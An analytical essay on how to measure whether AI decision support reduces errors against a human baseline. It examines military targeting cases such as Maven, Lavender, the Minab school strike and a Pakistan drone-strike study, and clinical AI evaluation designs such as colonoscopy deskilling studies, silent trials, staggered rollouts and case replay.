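The restraint argument applies only to the first row. Israel's air force seems to have been in that position, since it ran out of targets in earlier wars. But the directorate also shows that a determined government can find more targets by hiring people. If hundreds of analysts could have found 120 targets a day without AI, the software would account for only 30 of the 150 attacks. Slow approvals sometimes limited the American campaign against Islamic State, and at those times finding targets faster would mostly have lengthened the queue for approval.

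Sylvia holds policy responsible for the destruction. Israel has precise weapons with warheads of many sizes, dense surveillance of Gaza and lawyers who must sign off on every target, so Sylvia concludes that its commanders chose the level of destruction knowingly. This is compatible with the restraint argument, because software adds the most attacks where commanders already want many more than they can carry out. The number of attacks wanted in the second row may also rise, because commanders who want 40 a day when each target takes weeks of work may want more when a list of targets arrives every morning.

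An army short of targets could also bomb whole areas, so a shorter list might not mean less destruction. These explanations would be easier to separate with records of how many targets people and software each proposed, how many commanders approved, and how often aircraft waited for a target. Without such records, the strongest evidence that capacity mattered is Israel's earlier shortage of targets, which set in only after a few weeks of fighting. Software that removed this shortage would change little in a short campaign but much more in a war lasting months.

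## Targeting in war: claims without a recorded baseline

On 2 February 2024, US forces struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three troops at a base in Jordan. One missile destroyed a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing next to it. Later that month, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Project Maven's algorithms had helped find the targets.

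Two years later Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths, and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Central Command first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 its officer had described. If the second answer is true, the first means only that investigators found no record either way.

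In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), Jessica Dorsey, the law professor who criticised these systems with Bo, concludes that the military keeps no record of how it assessed each target. Alternatively, the records may exist, but the people who review civilian deaths may not consult them. Airwars, which has read hundreds of those reviews, says they cover whether a strike harmed civilians but not the technology that helped select the target.

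Even a record linking Maven to the car would not show that the software made a mistake. Maven's image recognition proposes objects to attack, and a separate estimate covers who else the blast might hurt. If the car was a lawful target, the error was in that estimate or in the decision to accept the risk. Central Command says it found no errors in the estimate.

### What a test would need

To test the claim that AI targeting spares civilians, researchers would have to compare strikes chosen with the software to strikes chosen without it, and know whom each strike killed. The table shows how much of this data exists for US air strikes.

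| What a test needs | What exists |
|---|---|
| A record of which targets the software proposed or helped to check | Central Command could not supply one for al-Qaim. By 2025 the agency that runs Maven was putting a standard label on AI-generated intelligence |
| A finding on who died, made the same way for every strike | Reviews of reported civilian harm, which the Pentagon sometimes revises years later |
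| Targets that people rejected, and threats they missed | No public record |
| Similar targeting decisions made without the software | No published comparison |
| Accuracy of human alone, human with AI and AI alone | Figures for human alone and AI alone, on recognising objects |

The military measures whether it hit what it aimed at. Two days after the February 2024 strikes, officials said that 84 of the 85 targets were destroyed or damaged (Liebermann and Bertrand, 2024, *The US destroyed or damaged 84 of its 85 targets*). That 99% success rate would be the same if half the buildings had been the wrong ones, because it doesn't measure whether the targets were chosen correctly.

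Counts of civilian deaths come more slowly. In December 2024 the military said that two civilians had "more likely than not" died, but Airwars points out that the statement covered strikes in two places, al-Qaim and a Syrian town. The Pentagon confirmed in a July 2025 report, 17 months after the strike, that a man had died at al-Qaim. Other admissions have taken longer. According to Task & Purpose, the Pentagon found that none of its operations in 2022 had harmed civilians, and later updated its figures for earlier years to say that US air strikes in Syria between 2017 and 2021 had killed 18 civilians, 12 of them in a single strike in June 2018.

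This delay makes whatever the military adopted most recently look better. Suppose a force mistakenly kills ten civilians every year, and acknowledges two of those deaths within a year and eight within five years. If it introduces software and compares the deaths acknowledged from the software's first year with those acknowledged from five years earlier, civilian deaths appear to have fallen by three-quarters, although the force still kills ten civilians a year.

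Some civilian deaths never enter the official count. CNA found that open-source data on drone strikes pointed to more civilian casualties than American officials suggested, and said one possible reason was that such deaths are hard to recognise from the air. Official statements can also imply that the error rate was zero, with or without AI. Klare reports that the White House claimed every target struck in Iran in 2026 was a legitimate military one, while journalists documented destroyed civilian buildings.

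The records may be missing partly because commanders bought the software for a purpose other than reducing errors. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that the military uses these systems primarily to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible (O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

### Maven's 60% and the analysts' 84%

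The most often quoted figures about Maven are that it identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), written in the month after the war with Iran began and also carried by Air Force Times, gives both figures in the present tense and credits them to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The figures are therefore at least two years older than the war and were not measured in Iran.

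The analysts in the comparison worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a summary of the Bloomberg article, gives an example of the task from 2020. At a base in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite pictures and picked out an old tank. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

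Recognising a tank in a picture is only part of targeting. When US forces hit a school at Minab on 28 February 2026, the error was about who used the building, not about recognising it as a building.

"Correct 60% of the time" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks in the pictures. The 40 it missed would then be false negatives, and the figure would not measure how often Maven marks a bus as a tank. Or it could mean that 60 of every 100 objects Maven called tanks were tanks, and the other 40 were false positives. Critics who quote the figure as evidence of danger to civilians need the second meaning, but it is unclear from the retellings which one applies.

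Accuracy also varies with the test. In Maven's first combat trials in the Middle East, at the end of 2017, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The later figure of 60% probably comes from different images and a different list of objects, so it does not show that the software got worse. Accuracy reportedly falls below 30% in difficult conditions, but accounts differ on what those are. Air Force Times mentions bad weather and poor visibility, while Airwars mentions deserts like western Iraq, where al-Qaim lies.

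The military has analysts work with Maven, but no figure exists for their accuracy when they do. Suppose analysts and Maven had separately judged the same 100 objects, with the analysts right about 84 and Maven about 60. Both would be right about at least 44. If the overlap were exactly 44, each object would have at least one correct judgment. Analysts who deferred to Maven only when it was wrong would then get 44 right, while those who deferred only when it was right would get all 100. The two published figures are therefore compatible with Maven making analysts much better or much worse.

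The system has also changed since 2024. The version that US forces used in Iran included Claude, Anthropic's language model. A test of how well software recognises tanks is weak evidence of how well a language model helps to rank targets.

### Lavender's 10% and who counts as a fighter

The Israeli magazine +972 reported that Lavender, the system that lists suspected fighters in Gaza, had a false positive rate of 10%, and that soldiers knew this and used it anyway (Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*). War on the Rocks (2026) notes that the reporting is politically contested.

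The 10% must be the share of listed names that were wrong, or about 3,700 of the 37,000 names Airwars reports. It cannot be a false positive rate in the strict sense, which is the share of non-fighters wrongly marked. If Lavender had scored 500,000 men, of whom 40,000 were fighters, a 10% false positive rate would have put 46,000 non-fighters on the list, more than the total number of names.

An obvious way to get such a figure is to have intelligence staff check a sample of names by hand against the military's other files on who belongs to Hamas. If those files rest on the same phone records or contacts that Lavender used, the checkers would repeat some of its mistakes, and the true share of wrong names would be higher than 10%.

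A person can also belong to an armed group without being a lawful target. At al-Qaim, Airwars records the deaths of up to three civilians, three to five medical workers of the Popular Mobilisation Forces (an Iranian-backed group partly integrated into the Iraqi state), and 11 other members of the group. International humanitarian law protects medical workers even when they belong to an armed force. If the highest figures are right, 19 people died. An evaluator who goes by membership would count three of them (16%) as people US forces should not have killed, and one who goes by the law would count eight (42%). The count of three is also uncertain, because most sources say that al-Rawi and another named man did not belong to any militant group, but one source lists them differently.

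Even basic categories can differ between reports. In March 2026 Airwars and The Independent published versions of the same investigation on the same day. Airwars cited authorities who said that attacks on Iran had killed more than 1,200 people, while The Independent cited a human rights group that said they had killed more than 1,200 civilians.

A targeting system's output can also affect its measured accuracy. If an army records a dead man as a fighter because the software listed him, it will count everyone it kills from the list as correctly identified.

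Wrong names account for only part of the harm, because soldiers reportedly attacked suspects in their homes. Suppose that 100 strikes each kill the listed man and three relatives, and that 10 of the names are wrong. The error rate for names is 10%, but 310 of the 400 dead, or 78%, are civilians. That ratio comes from the decision to bomb homes, not from the software.

Analysts made such lists before Lavender, but no published figure shows how many of their names were wrong. If 5% were wrong, the software doubled the error rate, but if 20% were, it halved it. Analysts do make such errors. In 2023 a US strike aimed at an al-Qaeda leader in Syria killed a civilian, and lawmakers wrote that an internal investigation had found evidence of confirmation bias in target selection, according to 3 News Now.

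### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while classes were under way. Reports of the number killed range from about 150 to 175:

- Bloomberg's investigation in September gave more than 150, including at least 123 children, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026).
- Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165.
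- Iranian state television gives 168, in Press TV's *Protest performance ‘Remember Minab’ held in Tehran* (2026).
- The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175.

The school had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was visible in satellite pictures. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with data on potential targets, still labelled the building as military. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to create the coordinates without checking it against current images.

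Early reports disagreed about the role of AI. Officials told reporters in March that an error by an AI-assisted system was unlikely, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. Just Security raised another possibility, that a system like Maven may have taken in the old label and passed it on in a way that made it look like a confident analytical judgment.

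In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged it. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, nobody saw the note because the systems involved did not exchange data. Automation bias, which could lead an officer to dismiss an alert, cannot explain this failure because no alert appeared.

The most detailed findings come from an internal Pentagon review that Bloomberg described in September. According to Erfan's (2026) summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, investigators blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, cuts to the office that protects civilians, and overreliance on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. Erfan's headline goes further than these findings, which list AI as one of several causes.

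The March and September accounts can both be right. People entered the wrong label long before the war, so software did not create it. The officers may also have relied on software when another look at the building would have revealed the playground. O'Connor reports a similar view from former officials, who say that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do and that the people using them may not have been able to keep up. In an evaluation of AI support, that would still count as an error by people using AI, even if the software worked as designed.

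All of this comes from unnamed officials. The military had evidence almost at once that the site of the school had been struck, according to the Associated Press (2026). But members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command then held on to it (Egypt Independent). They demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and the review was still unpublished when Bloomberg described it in September.

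### Would the earlier process have caught it?

The claim that AI caused the deaths at Minab implies that the officers would not have attacked the school without it. The human baseline is what officers did in practice before they had the software, which may have fallen short of American doctrine. Just Security explains that this doctrine requires targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources and not simply accept a code inherited from a database. The doctrine was in force in February 2026, and the officers reportedly did not follow it.

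At least once, people made much the same mistake without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after planners relied on an outdated map. Just Security also notes that although military lawyers review each target, a review based on the old label would not have revealed the error. The analyst's warning was lost in 2019, before the Pentagon used AI to choose targets on this scale.

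The officers in 1999 had far fewer targets to check. Before the attack on Iran, planners added hundreds of potential targets to their lists within weeks, which vastly expanded the database that someone had to review (Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*). The answer therefore depends on which parts of the earlier process are restored.

| Imagined alternative | Would someone have caught the error? |
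|---|---|
| No AI, same number of targets, same staff | Probably not, because officers would have had the same label and even less time for each target |
| No AI, far fewer targets | Perhaps, if an analyst with hours to spend had looked at a recent image |
| AI, with the civilian protection office at full strength | Perhaps, if the office had checked buildings next to bases |
| AI that compares every target with current images and maps | Probably, since the school was visible from above and had been online for years |

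These answers are guesses, but they explain why the same strike can be evidence both for and against AI targeting. In the second row, the software is to blame for the number of targets. The fourth row describes the kind of tool Lewis and Ilachinski want, which gives people a reason to hold fire. The staff cuts make the second row harder to judge, because the military reduced its checks on harm at about the time it expanded its use of AI.

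Like Barisha, Minab is a single case and provides little evidence about an error rate. An evaluation would also need to count the schools that the same system removed from a target list, and those cases produce no victims or news reports.

### Officers who trust people more

*Black Box Warfare*, by Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), provides the most direct evidence on how soldiers treat an AI's recommendation to attack. Participants in the experiment trusted human intelligence officers more than the targeting system, and the researchers found no automation bias.

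The comparison suits targeting well because commanders rarely decided alone before AI and relied on recommendations from analysts. A "no advice" group would have compared the software with a process that no army uses. Without such a group, however, the experiment cannot show whether advice from the software or from analysts improves on a commander's unaided judgment.

According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the extra detail that closed the gap in the second experiment was the source data behind each recommendation, with three items per strike. The commenter also wrote that participants were more likely to approve strikes if they were men, held conservative views or felt vengeful towards the adversary. If so, the human baseline would depend on who is on duty, as it does among sleep specialists and judges.

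The participants were wariest when many civilians were at risk, which might reassure critics of AI targeting. But at Minab the building was labeled as military, so nothing on file would have prompted that extra caution. To learn whether people catch such errors, experimenters would have to plant them, for example by labeling a school as a barracks, and then count how many participants noticed when the recommendation came from software and how many when it came from an analyst.

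The result also seems at odds with accounts from the war in Gaza. Airwars quotes an Israeli intelligence source who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, handled dozens a day, and felt like "a stamp of approval". The source may have been atypical. Or people may be wary of a machine's advice at first but stop being wary after reviewing many names, which a short experiment would miss.

### The "near certainty" rule in Pakistan

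Because somebody kept a list of American drone strikes in Pakistan, researchers could study the effect of a stricter targeting rule. In May 2013 President Obama announced that outside declared war zones the US would attack only with near certainty that it had identified the target correctly and that no civilians would die. The earlier standard, "reasonable certainty", allowed strikes on people who merely behaved like militants. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) estimates how many lives the stricter rule saved.

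The researchers took their data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which used news reports and official statements to record the lowest and highest estimates of deaths in each strike. They totaled the midpoints of these ranges by month. They did not use the government's figures, which the official who wrote the policy told them were too low.

A simple comparison of the years before and after the rule would mistake any gradual improvement for an effect of the rule. Raman and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a sudden jump. For month *m*, the model is

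*y*ₘ = *α* + *β* × Cutoffₘ + *f*(dateₘ) + *ε*ₘ

Here *y*ₘ is the number of civilians killed, Cutoffₘ is 0 before the rule and 1 after it, *f* is a trend over time whose slope may differ before and after the rule, and *ε*ₘ is chance variation. The trend accounts for gradual change, and *β* is the size of the jump on the date of the rule. The counterfactual is the earlier trend extended slightly past that date.

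Officials told the researchers that the stricter standard was in use well before the speech. Raman and colleagues put the cutoff at July 2011, where a statistical search also found a break in the data. The totals below come from their summary figures, with the period between the cutoff and the speech shown separately.

| Period | Strikes | Civilians killed | Civilians killed per strike | Civilians as a share of all deaths |
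|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 | 27% |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 | 12% |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 | 2% |

The model's main estimate is that the rule prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or about two per strike, and raised the share of the dead who were fighters by about 20 percentage points. Raman and colleagues also ran a simulation that gave each later strike a death toll drawn at random from strikes under Obama before the rule. The simulation suggested that the rule had saved 320 civilians. A rougher calculation gives a similar result. At 2.3 civilian deaths each, the 167 later strikes would have killed about 385 civilians, about 295 more than the 90 who died.

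The fall is large, but the evidence that the rule caused it is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Under the most cautious of the paper's three methods for calculating uncertainty, the estimated fall of 12 deaths a month has a p-value of 0.069, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. When the researchers used four years of data on each side of the cutoff instead of 22 months, the estimate shrank to 8.5 deaths and the p-value rose to 0.14. They found no significant change at the cutoff when they analysed individual strikes instead of monthly totals. They also chose the cutoff partly by finding where the data changed most, which is likely to make the fall look more significant than it is.

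Civilian deaths per strike also kept falling after July 2011. Officials may have phased the rule in, but better drones, more experienced crews, or a shortage of important targets could also explain the decline. Raman and colleagues could not separate these explanations by comparing Pakistan with Afghanistan, where the rule did not apply, because the Afghan data were too poor. Some of the fall in monthly deaths reflects fewer strikes. At the old rate of 2.3 civilian deaths per strike, the drop from 5.2 strikes a month to 3.2 would have cut civilian deaths from 11.9 a month to 7.3, but the actual figure after the cutoff was 1.7.

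It also remains uncertain how many of the dead were civilians. Bennett-Jones, using the same source, puts the civilian toll before the speech at between 416 and 953. The method can still work with a wide range as long as reporters classified the dead in the same way throughout. If they became more willing to call a dead man a militant around 2011, part of the jump would come from that change in reporting.

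Nobody measured the false negatives, meaning dangerous people whom the stricter rule spared. Lushenko, Raman and Kreps later argued that protecting civilians from drone strikes required no trade-off with security. Their study found no sudden change in the number of fighters killed at the cutoff, but its figures imply a longer-run fall from about 32 a month to 17. Whether that fall left more threats in place depends on who would otherwise have been killed.

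Even so, the study has much of what is missing for AI targeting: a public list of strikes with dates and death tolls, a known change in how people made decisions, and several years of records before and after that change. Journalists compiled the list for a campaign of about 430 strikes over more than a decade, while US forces attacked more than twice as many targets in Iran on the first day.

The Pakistan figures also make it hard to use a single human baseline. The same government, using armed drones there, killed an average of 2.3 civilians per strike in one period and 0.1 in another. Brookings describes the number of civilian deaths that officials will accept in a strike as a political calculation, and a fair test of targeting software would have to hold that limit constant. The war in Iran has no earlier months without Maven for comparison, because US forces used it from the first day.

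## Keeping a human baseline after AI is introduced

A hospital that recorded nothing before it bought an AI tool could still switch the tool off for a week and count its doctors' errors. But those doctors have worked with the tool, and may be better or worse than they would have been if they had never had it. The human baseline can drift for several reasons:

- People learn from the tool, as the Kenyan clinicians who triggered fewer red alerts over time seem to have done, or lose skills they no longer practise.
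- Colleagues without the tool pick up habits from those who have it.
- The cases change. A faster clinic sees patients it used to turn away, and the mix of patients also shifts with the season and with government policy.
- Developers replace the model. Earlier measurements then describe software that nobody uses, while staff may still trust the new version as much as they trusted the old one.

### Colonoscopy without AI, before and after

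The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres began using polyp detection software in late 2021, in a trial that turned it on or off depending on the date. Doctors therefore still did some colonoscopies without it, and the researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before launch. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

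| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch, no software | 795 | 28.4% |
| After launch, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After launch, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Comparing only the last two rows would suggest that the software raised detection by 2.9 points, but detection with the software was 3.1 points lower than in the first row. Each of these two smaller differences could be due to chance, but the software's apparent effect depends heavily on the baseline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many randomized trials overstate the benefit of this software because doctors in the control groups had also been using it. If so, part of the eight-point gain in the pooled colonoscopy trials came from control doctors having become worse at detection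 without the software.

Budzyń and colleagues think doctors came to rely on the software and became less focused without it. In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When software reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less effort watching for them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skills lapse, since doctors need them when the software fails or misleads. They recommend regular practice with the software off, and separate reporting of performance with and without it.

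The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before launch to 1,382 after it. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, or busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. After adjustment for age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma without the software were still 0.69 times what they had been before launch. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

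Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, so their autumn rates may have been high by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation and found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, so any growths the doctors were missing were mostly lower-risk.

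Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the AI software, then with it, then without it again, and counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

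| | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a loss of skill might fade once doctors stop using the software. The studies also measured different things, and a count that starts at 5 millimetres would not show a loss if the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas. For the less experienced Norwegian doctors, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

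Ordinary learning also makes it harder to interpret a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without the software did not decline after they began using it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a letter about that study, calls it a reassuring signal. In a reply to their critics, Budzyń and colleagues say their study was meant to generate a hypothesis, and they call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

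### Which effect a trial should estimate

If using the tool changes people, "human alone" can mean either people who have never had the tool or people who are used to it and have just lost it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that distinguish these two groups.

| Clinician's past cases | Advice on this case? | Accuracy |
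|---|---|---|
| Never had advice | No | 80% |
| Never had advice | Yes, for the first time | 86% |
| Always had advice | Yes | 84% |
| Always had advice | No, it has just been removed | 76% |

- The global effect compares always having advice with never having it: 84 − 80 = +4 points.
- The immediate effect is the change when advice first appears: 86 − 80 = +6.
- The habituation effect is the change that comes from being used to advice: 84 − 86 = −2.
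- The skilling effect is what past use does to unaided decisions: 76 − 80 = −4.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. The claim that AI support reduces errors is about the global effect, because it compares people using the tool with people working as they did before it was introduced. A hospital that switches the advice off for some cases and compares them with the rest would find a gain of 84 − 76 = 8 points, which is twice the global effect.

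A negative skilling effect is a reason to worry about AI outages. If advice does harm at first and helps later, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before clinicians use it on patients. If it helps at first but less later, they suggest refresher training, or giving advice only on the cases where it is most useful.

In a review of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. Many trials randomize case by case, so the same person sees advice on some cases and not on others. Suppose a tool answers a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, and advice makes clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it at first and another 20 points more likely once they have had advice on every recent case. Each extra point of agreement adds 0.6 points of accuracy, because the tool is right 80% of the time and wrong 20%. With advice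 on every case, accuracy would rise by 30 × 0.6 = 18 points. In a trial that shows advice on half the cases, the later increase in agreement would be only 10 points instead of 20, so the trial would find a gain of 20 × 0.6 = 12 points.

The bias can also make the tool look better than it is. If clinicians gradually learn from wrong alerts to ignore all alerts, they will learn this more slowly in a trial that shows half as many alerts than in full use. The Dane County trial also randomized by case. A test found no carry-over between cases, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect any.

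### Running the system silently before launch

A silent trial, also called shadow mode, collects the baseline before the tool can affect anyone:

1. The software processes live cases as they arrive and stores its output.
2. Clinicians decide as usual, without seeing the output.
3. Evaluators later compare both the clinicians' decisions and the stored output with the reference standard.

If people decide cases without seeing the AI's output, evaluators can measure how people and the AI each perform alone on the same cases, and how often they disagree. This cannot show how people will use the AI's advice once they see it.

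Silent testing also reveals software that works only on its developers' data. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts from scans which infants with swollen kidneys have a blockage. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random infant with a blockage above a random infant without one, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format all differed from the development data. After the developers corrected for this, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests.

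Testing AI without showing its output to radiologists can be simple to approve, because nothing changes for the patient. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that hiding the output let a British hospital trust approve the test as a service evaluation. If the software flags a cancer that the radiologist misses, evaluators who look only months later could leave the patient untreated. A separate reader can protect the patient by checking such cases as soon as the radiologist's decision is on file, when the check can no longer influence it.

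The baseline's main weakness is that it becomes outdated. A silent trial in 2026 provides little evidence about the unaided skill of staff in 2029 or the patients they will see. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that silent evaluation is not yet standardized, and that there is little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire models afterwards.

### Staggered rollout

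In a staggered rollout, also called a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the tool, but a random draw decides when. A trial that involved no AI, *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse*, shows the steps:

1. Ten hospitals worked as usual for 24 weeks while researchers collected baseline data.
2. Every two weeks after that, one more hospital began the new programme, in random order.
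3. The trial ended once all ten were using it.

For about 18 weeks, some hospitals had the programme and others did not, so a wave of flu in that period would have affected both groups. Comparing these groups separates the effect of a tool from changes over time, which the Polish comparison could not do.

*AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* describes a staggered rollout of pneumonia software in 16 American hospitals, with 6,848 emergency patients. After the hospitals introduced it, the odds of dying within 30 days were 0.62 times as high as before (95% interval 0.49 to 0.79), although clinicians used the software in only 67% of eligible visits. That is a large drop, given that the software raised the share of antibiotic prescriptions that followed guidelines only from 83.5% to 90.2%. Changes in case mix can bias such trials, even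 when the rollout is staggered. If software leads doctors to diagnose mild pneumonia more often, the death rate among pneumonia patients will fall even if nobody gets better care.

Chance is hard to rule out when only a few sites adopt an AI tool in stages. Four Korean hospitals adopted a cardiac arrest alert this way between April 2025 and March 2026, and the researchers expect to submit their first results in 2027 (*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*). Four hospitals can switch in at most 24 different orders, so even the most favourable order has at least a 4% chance of being drawn at random.

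A staggered rollout also ends without a baseline, because every site has the tool by then. Wang and Baiocchi propose staggering removals too, so that some clinicians always have the tool, some never do, some start at each step and some stop at each step. Comparing those who have just stopped with those who never started gives the skilling effect, meaning how past use of the tool changes unaided decisions. However, each comparison rests on fewer people. In one set of simulations with growing automation bias, this design estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization only above about 175 clinicians when the bias was strong, and above about 3,700 when it was weak. If colleagues influence one another, researchers may have to randomize whole sites.

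### Withholding advice at random

An organisation can also keep a baseline running after launch by hiding the advice on a few cases:

1. The software processes every case.
2. A random draw hides the output in, say, one case in ten, and the screen tells the user that no advice is available, so that nobody mistakes a blank for an all-clear.
3. The system records the hidden output, the result of the draw and the odds used.
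4. Evaluators compare errors in the two groups.

A clinic with 20,000 cases a year and an error rate of about 10% would be able to measure the difference in error rates with and without AI advice to within about 1.4 percentage points by hiding the advice on 2,000 cases. Both sets of cases come from the same period, so seasons and new kinds of patients cannot distort the comparison.

But the people deciding the cases where its advice is hidden are used to the tool, like the Polish doctors on days when the software was off. The tool looks better than it is if they have lost skill, and worse if they have learned from it. A partial remedy is to randomize both clinicians and cases. Some clinicians get advice on none of their cases, some on a random half and some on all, and evaluators compare the unaided cases of the first two groups. Any gap shows how much past advice changes unaided decisions.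 Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, note that researchers in other fields use such designs to study spillovers, but that few studies of people using algorithms do.

### Replaying cases without the advice

With replay, every patient gets the usual care with AI, and afterwards somebody who has not seen the advice or the first decision judges some of the same cases again. Replaying every case would cost too much, so Khosravi and Huo, having found that clinicians with AI beat clinicians alone but not AI alone in six settings, propose a method called TEAM-DESIGN for choosing which cases to replay:

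1. On a small pilot set, the organisation runs all three ways of deciding: human alone, human with AI, and AI alone.
2. The pilot shows which comparison is closer to failing, and in which cases it is hard to predict how the human alone or the AI alone would do.
3. Each new case gets two probabilities, one for a replay by a human alone and one for a replay by the AI alone.
4. Random draws decide which replays happen, and the organisation records the probabilities.
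5. The human with AI passes only if it beats both alternatives by more than chance could explain.

The probability of replaying a case follows a square-root rule. A case is twice as likely to be replayed as another if the squared error in predicting its result is four times as large, and half as likely if replaying it costs four times as much. More of the budget goes to the comparison that needs more evidence.

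The method corrects for this uneven selection by weighting the replayed cases. A case with a replay probability of 0.2 counts five times, because it represents itself and four similar cases that nobody replayed. Suppose clinicians alone would get 60% of 500 hard cases right and 90% of 500 easy ones, or 75% overall.

| | Replay probability | Cases replayed | Right | Weight | Right after weighting |
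|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 0.8 | 400 | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Easy cases | 0.2 | 100 | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Total | | 500 | 330 | | 750 of 1,000 |

A plain average of the replays would give 330 out of 500, or 66%, and make unaided clinicians look worse than they are. The weighted total gives the true 75%. TEAM-DESIGN also uses the pilot data to predict the result of every case and applies the weights only to the prediction errors, which makes the estimate more precise. Bad predictions widen the margin of error but do not bias the estimate.

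In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, TEAM-DESIGN correctly found that the human with AI beat both alternatives 77% of the time, compared with 65% for a standard method that considers only uncertainty and cost. When the comparisons were equally hard, the figures were 39% for TEAM-DESIGN and 44% for the standard method. In a test built on real chest X-ray readings, replaying a fifth of the cases left a typical error about as large as the gain being measured, so replaying a small number of cases can detect only a large benefit.

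Replay suits X-rays, since the second reader sees the same image as the first. It suits clinic visits less well, because the second clinician has only the notes, and bail decisions even less well, because of the selective labels problem. Using the tool may also have changed how the replaying clinicians judge cases. To measure this, a hospital can have its current staff judge the same set of old cases, without AI advice, before launch and every year afterwards. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the error rate must come from the staff or from chance.

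### Ethics, cost and secrecy

Withholding a tool that works from a patient who needs it is hard to defend, but software is often thought to work only because it scored well on test data. The Polish trial did not need patients' consent, partly because the device was already approved and minimally invasive, and colonoscopy with or without it was routine care. When critics asked whether withholding the software put patients at a disadvantage, Budzyń and colleagues replied that randomized trials show better detection with it, but many observational studies do not.

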